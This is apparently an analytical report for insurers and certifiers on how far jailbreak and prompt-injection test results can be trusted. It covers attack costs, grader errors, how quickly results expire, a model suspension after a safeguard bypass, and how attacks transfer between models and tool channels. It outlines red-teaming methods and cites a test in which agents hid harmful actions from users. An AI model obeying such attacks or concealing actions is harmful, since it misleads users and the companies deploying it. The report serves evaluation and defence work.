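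For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final answers to past conversations with GPT-5.5, then used an automatic grader to count policy violations. It forecast, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the result with that model's real traffic, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. This seems precise enough to help an insurer covering mistakes in ordinary use. The forecast is much less informative about jailbreaks, because few ordinary users try hard to break the model, and the simulation measured the model's answers rather than the output of the full set of safeguards.

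All these forecasts hold only if future prompts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues say their misuse forecasts apply only to attackers who do not adapt.

### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 attacks

A cost to jailbreak measures the attacker's effort. The best-known recent figures come from FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from blocks that tend to work in practice.

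They tested the attacks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technically detailed and half plainly malicious. Running everything on everything would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Every attack faced eight requests from the domain and advanced if it worked on at least four.
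2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and advanced if they worked on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
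| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any model, so someone who did might do better still. The published costs come from random search, so they are probably too high for an attacker with similar experience to the expert's.

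The totals also hide differences between domains. The researchers' cost estimates by domain include universal jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the five domains, but none for biology. A single cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore mislead someone concerned only with biological weapons.

Filters outside the model probably explain much of Claude Fable 5's result. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, the service rejected all of them before the model began to answer. The result may not hold for a buyer whose product reaches the model through different filters.

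### How the cost formula works

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten minor variations on one trick expose only one weakness. They therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak.

Their attacker works through candidate attacks in random order. It tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. It tests the remaining candidates further, for a total of 103 attempts each, and stops at the first one that works on at least 75% of them. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the number of attempts needed to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of accepting a candidate at the lower rate and an 80% chance of accepting one at the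 higher rate.

The expected cost is the product of four factors. The last column works through an invented example.

| Factor | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | Average charge for using the model | $0.10 |
| Attempts per candidate | 8 + *s* × (103 − 8), where *s* is the average chance of passing the screen | 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 |
| Candidates tried | Number in the pool ÷ the sum of *w*, where *w* is a candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the confirmation | 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 |
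| Redundancy | Effective number of successes ignoring overlap ÷ effective number allowing for it | 20 ÷ 6.9 = 2.9 |
| **Expected cost** | Product of the four | **about $185** |

To calculate *w*, the researchers first give unreliable candidates less weight. A candidate that works on half the requests or fewer gets no weight, and one that works on at least 90% gets full weight. The redundancy factor depends on how many building blocks the successful candidates share. In the example, 20 equally reliable jailbreaks that each overlap 10% with every other count as about seven distinct ones, which nearly triples the expected cost.

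The cost depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 per jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The formula gives $206 for the same model and domain, or $954 if the attacker skips the screen and runs the full confirmation on every candidate. All three figures are defensible, but they measure slightly different things. The formula's results also depend on its settings. Increasing the screen from eight requests to 30 raises the median across domains from $164 to $323 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $979 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same at every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more robust than the dollar amounts.

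When no candidate works, the sum of *w* is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three and replace the sum with three, because finding no successes in a pool is still consistent with an expected three. This gives the bound of $14,200 for a model and domain where they found no universal jailbreak.

That bound warrants caution because it is the same $14,200 for every such model and domain, and for attackers with and without a screen. Prices and numbers of attempts differ across these cases, so the formula would normally give different answers. The figure therefore looks more like a common cap than a separate estimate for each model.

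The bound also applies to the average cost, so the researchers' claim that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount is too strong. In a random search, about one attacker in ten succeeds after spending no more than a tenth of the average, which would be $1,420 if the true average were exactly $14,200.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

The price per attempt covers only the charge for using the model. The formula has no term for the attacker's time or for replacing banned accounts, and it assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit rather than having to build one. The published costs are therefore too low for many real attackers.

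The researchers also deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target, partly because running them against so many requests would have been expensive. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. An adaptive attack could therefore cost less than the $14,200 bound.

The automated grader also missed some successes. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand, and colleagues rechecked the answers where the label and the grade differed. The grader had missed 58 (23.6%) of the 246 answers that people finally judged to be jailbreaks. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers. The miss rate was 33% for biology and 11% for cyber.

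These misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it sounds. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes evenly across attacks, an attack that works on 90% of requests will score about 69% and fail. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Some attacks that the researchers counted as failures may have been good enough for a real attacker.

If a grader misses a known share of successful jailbreaks, a tester can correct the rule-of-three bound by dividing it by the share the grader catches. For 5,000 attempts with no recorded success, a miss rate of 23.6% raises the bound from 0.06% to about 0.08%. This correction works only if the misses are spread evenly across the kinds of harmful answer. If the grader always misses one kind, the test could record zero successes however often that kind occurs.

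The miss rate is also least certain for the models with the best results. The hand-labelled sample included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the final labels counted none as a jailbreak, so the sample can't show how often the grader misses jailbreaks of these two models. The first round of labelling found five jailbreaks among the GPT-5.5 answers, all missed by the grader, but the reviewers reversed all five labels. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers balanced the sample between answers the grader had passed and failed, so the miss rate in the full run could differ from 23.6%.

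Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks vary in severity. His point about severity is fair, because Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but did not directly check whether they were accurate or would help someone cause harm. They cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make capable models' answers much worse, which weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it.

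An incomplete test can still show that a weakness exists. The 18 universal jailbreaks that random search found in Gemini 3.1 Pro remain a problem even if nobody has assessed the rest of its safeguards. Shah's warning applies more strongly to the good results, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not receive a comprehensive assessment either.

### Two tests of GPT-5.5

In the week of June 29, 2026, FAR.AI ran its attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already found one. According to OpenAI, that jailbreak got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, and took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop.

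| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Developed by experts over six hours | 1,500 fixed in advance |
| Cyber requests | Supplied by OpenAI | FAR.AI's own set of 72 |
| Setting | Included agents working over many turns | One message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up |
| Safeguards | A version that OpenAI later changed | Those on the API in the week of June 29 |

The institute and FAR.AI probably did not test the same safeguards. OpenAI made several updates after the institute reported its jailbreak, and the institute could not verify the final configuration because of a setup error in the version it received. FAR.AI tested through the API, and OpenAI added a description of the API's safeguards to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* on April 24, 2026. FAR.AI's result could therefore mean that OpenAI had fixed the problem, or that preset attacks were too weak to find it.

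The results for GPT-5.6 make the second explanation more plausible. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13 and again found nothing. OpenAI reports in its July 9 system card that the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing so far, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

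The institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw in real time how the filters classified each attempt. Ordinary attackers lack this information and would probably need longer. Even so, the institute's results are good evidence that capable people can find jailbreaks that FAR.AI's method misses.

A zero reported from OpenAI's own automated search has the same problem. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one let an attacker solve 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. After further changes to the safeguards, that rate fell to 0%, but this result covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

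Hours of expert work may be a more useful measure than dollars for well-defended models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Every system tested still broke eventually. At an assumed $500 an hour, eight hours of expert work would cost $4,000, well below the $14,200 that FAR.AI's method gives for GPT-5.6 Sol.

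## How long a result lasts and what ends it

It will always be true that none of the vendor's 5,000 jailbreak attempts on version 4.1 of its customer-service assistant succeeded in March. But that result can stop being good evidence about the assistant customers are using, sometimes within days. Four kinds of change can cause this.

| Change | Invented example | What the March test no longer covers |
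|---|---|---|
| A better attack appears | In April a researcher publishes a technique that was not among the vendor's 50 | Attackers who use the new technique |
| The model or its filters change | In May the vendor moves to version 4.2 | Possibly everything, including old attacks that used to fail |
| The system gains tools or data | In June the assistant starts reading customers' emails and issuing refunds | Instructions hidden in emails, and larger losses from each success |
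| The likely attackers change | In July the retailer opens the assistant to people without an account | Strangers who cannot lose an account by misusing it |

The vendor decides when to update the assistant or give it new tools, so the vendor can plan a new test for the same week. But it can't control when someone invents an attack, and it may learn of the attack long after attackers do.

### When someone builds a better attack

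Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic runs around its Claude models. Human testers spent more than 3,700 hours attacking them and fully succeeded only once, but in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an automated attack that broke them and cost about $330 to run.

That figure leaves out most of the effort. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack on the classifiers needed about 660,000 queries, and the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. Repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. If the filters flagged one query in ten and the company banned an account after 50 flags, an ordinary attacker would use up about 1,300 accounts. The institute adds that Anthropic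 designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and its result does not show that they fail to do so.

However, an attacker pays the development cost only once. The same method beat the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210. So the $330 is best read as the cost of one more attack for someone who already has a working program. If such a program became public, people with far less skill could use it. A test that assumed attackers were unskilled would then be out of date, even though the system had not changed. The institute withheld its code and some details of the method to make this less likely.

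According to Timm and colleagues, Anthropic launched the classifiers in its products in May 2025, nine months before the institute published its attack. A twelve-month certificate issued at launch would have had three months left at publication. The attack must have worked for some time before February, because the institute told both companies about it before publishing. An insurer that waits for published attacks will therefore learn of some of them late.

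### When a repair makes an old result too pessimistic

Anthropic and OpenAI have since added measures aimed at the institute's attack. The $330 figure may now be much too low, so an insurer that relied on it could overcharge for the repaired service or refuse to cover it. The institute warns that better classifiers alone may not stop the attack, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. Someone would have to run the attack again to find out how much the repairs helped.

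Prompt injection results can become outdated in the same way. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, reports that OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which succeeded more often than human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and this training substantially cut the success rate of prompt injections. A buyer who judged GPT-5.6 by injection tests on an earlier model would probably overestimate the risk.

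The UK institute's records of how long its staff needed to jailbreak different systems give some idea of how fast defences can improve. Davies made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) | Over 42 |
| One model, by type of harm | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 30 |
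| Latest models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

On these figures, the type of harm made nearly as much difference as six months of progress. A certificate that listed only the five-hour figure would badly mislead a buyer worried about something other than biology.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough" metric. The team broke the older model with a public attack they already knew, so the ten minutes reflect little more than the time needed to try it. The team had also been breaking safeguards for two years, and most newcomers would need longer. The comparison covers only two models, so it cannot establish a general rate of improvement.

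Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers for particular harms, and only slightly to models becoming more capable. This matters for an underwriter who hopes that next year's model will be safer, because developers have put much of their effort into biological weapons and cyberattacks and may have done little to stop a customer from talking a retailer's chatbot into a refund. Davies also expects attacks to become more sophisticated, because the institute has found new ones each time defenders have made progress.

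### When an update helps in one domain only

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29, 2026, and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. Ten of its expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about level or rose. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

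A buyer worried about biological weapons would have had a reason to upgrade, but an insurer covering cyberattacks would not. An overall score could have hidden the improvement in biology, and a report on biology alone would have left out the lack of progress in every other area.

Timm and colleagues let Grok 4.5 write answers of up to 30,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 8,192 for Grok 4.3. A longer answer has more room for harmful detail, but under the lower limit the researchers saw signs that an answer may have been cut off in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The different limits are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference in results.

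The zero for biology is less certain because FAR.AI's automated grader missed a larger share of successful jailbreaks in biology than in any other area. Having people read a sample of Grok 4.5's biology answers would probably be more informative than repeating the automated test.

An update can also leave a known weakness in place. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

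After an update, a buyer should therefore probably assume that a known jailbreak still works until someone has tried it on the new version, which is quick and cheap to do. The buyer should not assume that a clean result still holds, because the update may have opened a weakness that the old attacks would not find. Rerunning those attacks is a useful way to check whether the update damaged existing defences, but Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well because developers patch them, so they adapted the underlying techniques into new prompts.

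### When the system gains tools or attracts different attackers

FAR.AI sent all its attacks as chat messages and did not let the models act as agents. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, but that result is weak evidence about a product in which the same model reads files and runs code. Tools also give attackers another way to attack the model, and Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes treat tool results as more authoritative than the user's messages.

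New tools can raise the insurer's costs even if the attack success rate stays the same, so a jailbreak test that records only success rates would not show the increase. In the earlier loss calculation for the customer-service assistant, two claims of $40,000 cost the insurer $30,000 a year after a $25,000 deductible on each. If the power to issue refunds doubled the average loss to $80,000, the two claims would cost the insurer $110,000, nearly four times as much, because the deductible would stay the same.

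The likely attackers can also change while the system stays the same. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that people refused by one model will probably try others. If so, a vendor could face more attacks because a competitor improved its safeguards.

A change in who can use a model can also end a result. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity. A test might show that Mythos 5's safeguards were adequate for those partners. That result would no longer be relevant if Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to everyone, even if the model and filters stayed the same.

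### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The Miami Herald quoted a person close to the company as saying the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

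Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the US. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

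The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view the technique unblocked only requests within that margin. Weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security,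 read the findings, which Anthropic had shown her, and agreed that they showed ordinary defensive work.

Officials described the risk very differently. One told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything,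 and said the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

The main technical disagreement is over how much the bypass let users do. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were easy, because much weaker models could do the same things. It does not show that the technique would have failed on harder tasks, and the officials' account implies that it could work on them. To settle this, someone would have to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 could complete. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but most of the public technical detail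 comes from Anthropic.

How long a claim holds also depends heavily on its wording. The claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak still held after Amazon's report, at least on Anthropic's account of it. A claim that nobody could bypass Fable 5's safeguards would have held for three days at most.

### The repaired product and the lost service

The Fable 5 that returned in July had different safeguards from the one released in June. The pre-launch testers attacked the original filters. FAR.AI ran its attacks in the week of July 13, so its result applies to the repaired version. If a report names only "Claude Fable 5", readers can't tell which safeguards the testers attacked.

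The repair was also fairly narrow. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier blocks the reported prompt but leaves the model able to find the same vulnerabilities. The 99% figure therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker who changes the technique would succeed. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help a cyberattacker. An insurer would want someone other than Anthropic to check both parts of that claim, preferably with variations on the original technique.

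When the new classifier blocks a request, the service sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A customer who thinks they are using one model may therefore be getting answers from two, and a change to either could alter test results. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so Anthropic's customers would need to repeat their tests of ordinary performance as well as security.

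The immediate loss from the episode was that customers could not use Fable 5 for about 19 days. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak of the model that led to a harmful result. Its other models stayed available, which would have limited the loss for firms that could switch quickly. For example, a retailer that normally earns $4,000 a day through an assistant built on Fable 5, and keeps three quarters of that with a substitute model, would lose $1,000 a day, or about $19,000 over the suspension.

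Liability insurance would not cover that loss. First-party insurance might, if the policy covers shutdowns at a supplier and does not exclude government orders. No attack success rate would have helped an underwriter predict the loss, because the loss depended on how the government reacted to a single report. Knowing whether the retailer could switch models would have been much more useful.

The risk of another interruption continued after July 1. In a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

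### Is there evidence for a validity period of 3 or 12 months?

Nothing in the UK institute's work, FAR.AI's tests or the Fable 5 episode supports a fixed validity period of 3 or 12 months. The one-month period in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is also arbitrary, as they acknowledge.

The observed intervals vary too much to suggest a standard period. Amazon's report raised doubts about Fable 5 within three days of its release, and Anthropic had changed the safeguards within 22 days. The attack on Constitutional Classifiers became public nine months after their launch. FAR.AI tested the latest public models from four developers in the week of June 29, and two weeks later it was testing newer models from three of them. For most of those developers, a three-month certificate issued after the first round would soon have described an older model, though it could still have been useful to a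 buyer who stayed on that version.

These cases are also a poor basis for estimating how long a result lasts on average, because breaks and suspensions are much more likely to make the news than a test result that still holds after a year.

To estimate a validity period properly, researchers would need to keep many systems unchanged, attack them every month with the best current methods and the same amount of effort, and record when each one first failed. Gray Swan and FAR.AI instead organise their testing around new releases, so their results are useful for comparing models but do not show how quickly a clean result on one model becomes unreliable.

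A simple calculation shows why a result would last longer for some vendors than for others. If changes that would spoil a result arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that the result still holds after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Each kind of change contributes to λ its yearly number multiplied by the chance that one such change spoils the result, and λ is the sum of these contributions. The numbers below are invented.

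| Kind of change | Times per year | Chance that each spoils the result | Spoiling changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack technique | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Model or filter update | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| New tool or data source | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| New group of attackers | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| **Total (λ)** | | | **1.5** |

This vendor's result has a 69% chance of still holding after three months and a 22% chance after twelve. If the vendor freezes the model, filters and tools, λ falls to 0.6, and the chances rise to 86% and 55%. However, freezing the system also stops the vendor from repairing weaknesses, which would probably raise the chance that each new attack technique works. The calculation holds that chance constant.

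A vendor that updates its filters every day, like the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, could not reasonably treat its test result as expired after every update. It would need to run a quick automated check after each update and a fuller test after larger changes.

A certifier may still want a fixed end date, because vendors will sometimes fail to notice or report a change. Three months is safer than twelve, but the choice is a judgement about cost and risk, and the certificate should not present it as a measurement of how long the result stays valid. The date should be a maximum, with a retest due sooner if the system changes or someone publishes an attack that works on it.

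## When one attack works on many systems

When a researcher publishes a jailbreak for one assistant, an insurer needs to know whether the attack also works on the other assistants it insures. An attack transfers when it was developed on one system and also succeeds against another system, version or task. Transfer affects how far a tester can reuse a result and whether an insurer could face many claims at once.

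### From one model to another

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to find strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. They then sent the same strings to commercial models whose workings they could not see. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the attack worked 86.6% of the time against GPT-3.5 but only 46.9% of the time against GPT-4. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out that attackers can therefore use open models to prepare attacks on closed ones. This helps them avoid detection, because nobody can ban them for experimenting on their own computers.

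The method has transferred much less well in later tests. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed strings on Vicuna and Llama 2 7B, then tried them on customised versions of eight open models. The strings worked 40.2% of the time on versions of Llama 2 7B itself, but only 0.6% to 21.8% on versions of the other seven. The lowest rate was for Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the same family.

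Transfer rates reported in 2026 vary widely. *JailBound* (2026) developed text prompts on one open model and sent them unchanged to other models. *ICON* (2026) did the same with multi-turn conversations that had already worked on one model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used an altered image.

| Attack | Developed on | Tried on | Success rate |
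|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | Qwen2.5 14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| Text prompts | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Text prompts | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Text prompts | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.2% |
| Conversations | Claude 4.5 | GPT-4o | 95.9% |
| Conversations | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | 67.9% |
| Image | Qwen2-VL 7B | GPT-5 | 26% (24% with no attack) |
| Image | Qwen2-VL 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (30% with no attack) |

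The image barely changed GPT-5's rate of harmful answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer with it than without it. The researchers suspect the image transferred poorly because their small open model was too unlike the large commercial ones. The conversations transferred far better, partly because the test left out any that had failed on the first model. *SoK* (2026) compared many attacks and found that even the best transferred only about 43% of the time on average.

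Some of the variation also comes from grading. *For Research Purpose Only* tried its attack on GPT-5.6 Sol after disclosing it to developers. One grading model scored a version of the attack as successful on 8% of requests, while another scored the same version at 50%. An underwriter who reads that an attack "transfers" should ask who graded the answers and how often the model gave harmful answers with no attack.

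### Attacks that beat the strongest models

The largest body of evidence on whether attacks transfer between models comes from a prompt injection competition run by Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model.

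Attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. If someone breaks the most robust model on the market, an insurer should probably worry about all its policies. A successful attack on a weak model is much weaker evidence that strong models are vulnerable.

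The comparison included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, so the figures for that model are rough. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model where they had originally worked. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack does not transfer. Five failed attempts are much stronger evidence, since an attack that works half the time has only about a 3% chance of failing all five.

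One participant's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with minor changes of wording. This kind of attack should concern an insurer most, because anyone who has the template needs little skill to use it on another target.

Similar models tend to share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models and found that strong jailbreaks never transferred poorly between those with very similar internal workings. But some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so an insurer can't assume that models from different companies will fail separately.

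### Techniques last longer than prompts

Developers can patch the exact wording of a public jailbreak while leaving the underlying technique usable. Timm and colleagues measured how much each technique in FAR.AI's toolkit added by comparing the success rates of attacks with and without it. Some techniques helped consistently across domains and across the models in which the researchers had found universal jailbreaks, while others helped only in some combinations of model and domain.

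Even the broadly useful techniques produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's results show transfer among the weaker models it tested, but not whether the same techniques could be adapted to jailbreak the stronger ones. Most of the universal jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain, while the expert's more often worked in three or more. A tester who finds a jailbreak for cyber requests should try it in the other domains before reporting how broadly it works.

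New versions of a model can inherit old weaknesses. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks on Grok 2 often worked on Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 with little adaptation, although it did not measure how often. Other updates have made attacks less successful. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. An update can also leave a model more vulnerable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded 1,282 harmful answers from Fable 5.1 and 620 from Fable 5, even though it used half as many families of attack on Fable 5.1.

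### One model in many products

Two firms can build on the same model but give it different tools, instructions and permissions. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) show how much these differences can matter. They gave 13 models the same malicious instruction, either in the result a tool returned or in the description that tells the model what the tool does.

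| Model | Success through tool results | Success through tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A buyer would choose Gemini 3 Flash from the first column alone but GPT-4.1 from the second alone. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 swapped order between the columns. Large gaps were uncommon, though. For half the models, testing only tool results understated the worse of the two rates by at most 1.4 percentage points.

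Two defences, spotlighting and repeating the user's request, greatly reduced attacks through tool results but left much more risk from attacks through tool descriptions. A firm that connects its agent to tools written by strangers would need to test both routes.

The agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, may also matter, but the evidence is weaker. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks and found attack success rates between 40.0% and 48.6%. They conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and framework. That is plausible, but they tested at most 120 scenarios per framework. If we treat the runs as separate samples, the 8.6-point gap has a standard error of at least 6 points, so chance could explain it.

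Restricting what an agent can do may protect it whichever model it uses. *SecureGARD* (2026) tested the same permission rules with five models, and no attack in a fixed set succeeded on any of them. When not under attack, the agents completed between 23.4% and 61.4% of their legitimate tasks, depending on the model. This is encouraging for a firm that wants to change models without losing protection, though an adaptive attacker might still succeed.

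Some firms also customise the model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. Tan and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the public base model but could not send messages to the customised product. Their best attack still worked 62.6% to 89.0% of the time, averaged across five customised versions of each base model. When they gave some versions extra training on human preferences, the success rate fell by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

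The researchers first had to train the attack on four other customised versions of the same base model. An older method that used only the base model succeeded 9.4% to 39.6% of the time. All the models were fairly small and lacked a commercial product's filters. Still, fine-tuning a model for a company's needs does not reliably remove its jailbreaks.

### When a tester can reuse a result

An attack that works on one deployment will quite likely work on others that use the same model, unless something outside the model stops it. A clean result on a base model, however, does not show that a customised agent is safe, because the agent may have new weak points.

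| How the new deployment differs from the tested one | After a clean test | After a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version, filters, instructions, tools and permissions | Reuse the result while it is current | Assume the attack works |
| Different tools or permissions | Repeat the injection tests through every new channel | Assume the model obeys, then check what the agent could reach |
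| Different filters or instructions | Repeat the test | Try the attack several times |
| Fine-tuned version of the model | Repeat the test | Try the attack, and expect many to work |
| Different model | Repeat the test | Try the attack, especially if it beat a stronger model |

Suppose the vendor sells the customer-service assistant to 50 retailers. If all 50 use identical settings, one good test can cover all of them. If ten also let the assistant issue refunds, the vendor should test each of those ten, or only one if their refund tools and limits are the same. Each retailer would need to confirm its settings in writing, because the vendor may not know what a retailer has changed.

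Earlier results can also help a tester decide where to start. Sakib and colleagues used data from three kinds of office task to predict whether tool results or tool descriptions would be the weaker channel in a fourth kind, and were right 76.9% of the time. That is enough to set priorities, but a tester who tested only the predicted channel would miss the weaker one nearly a quarter of the time.

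### Two hundred policies and one jailbreak

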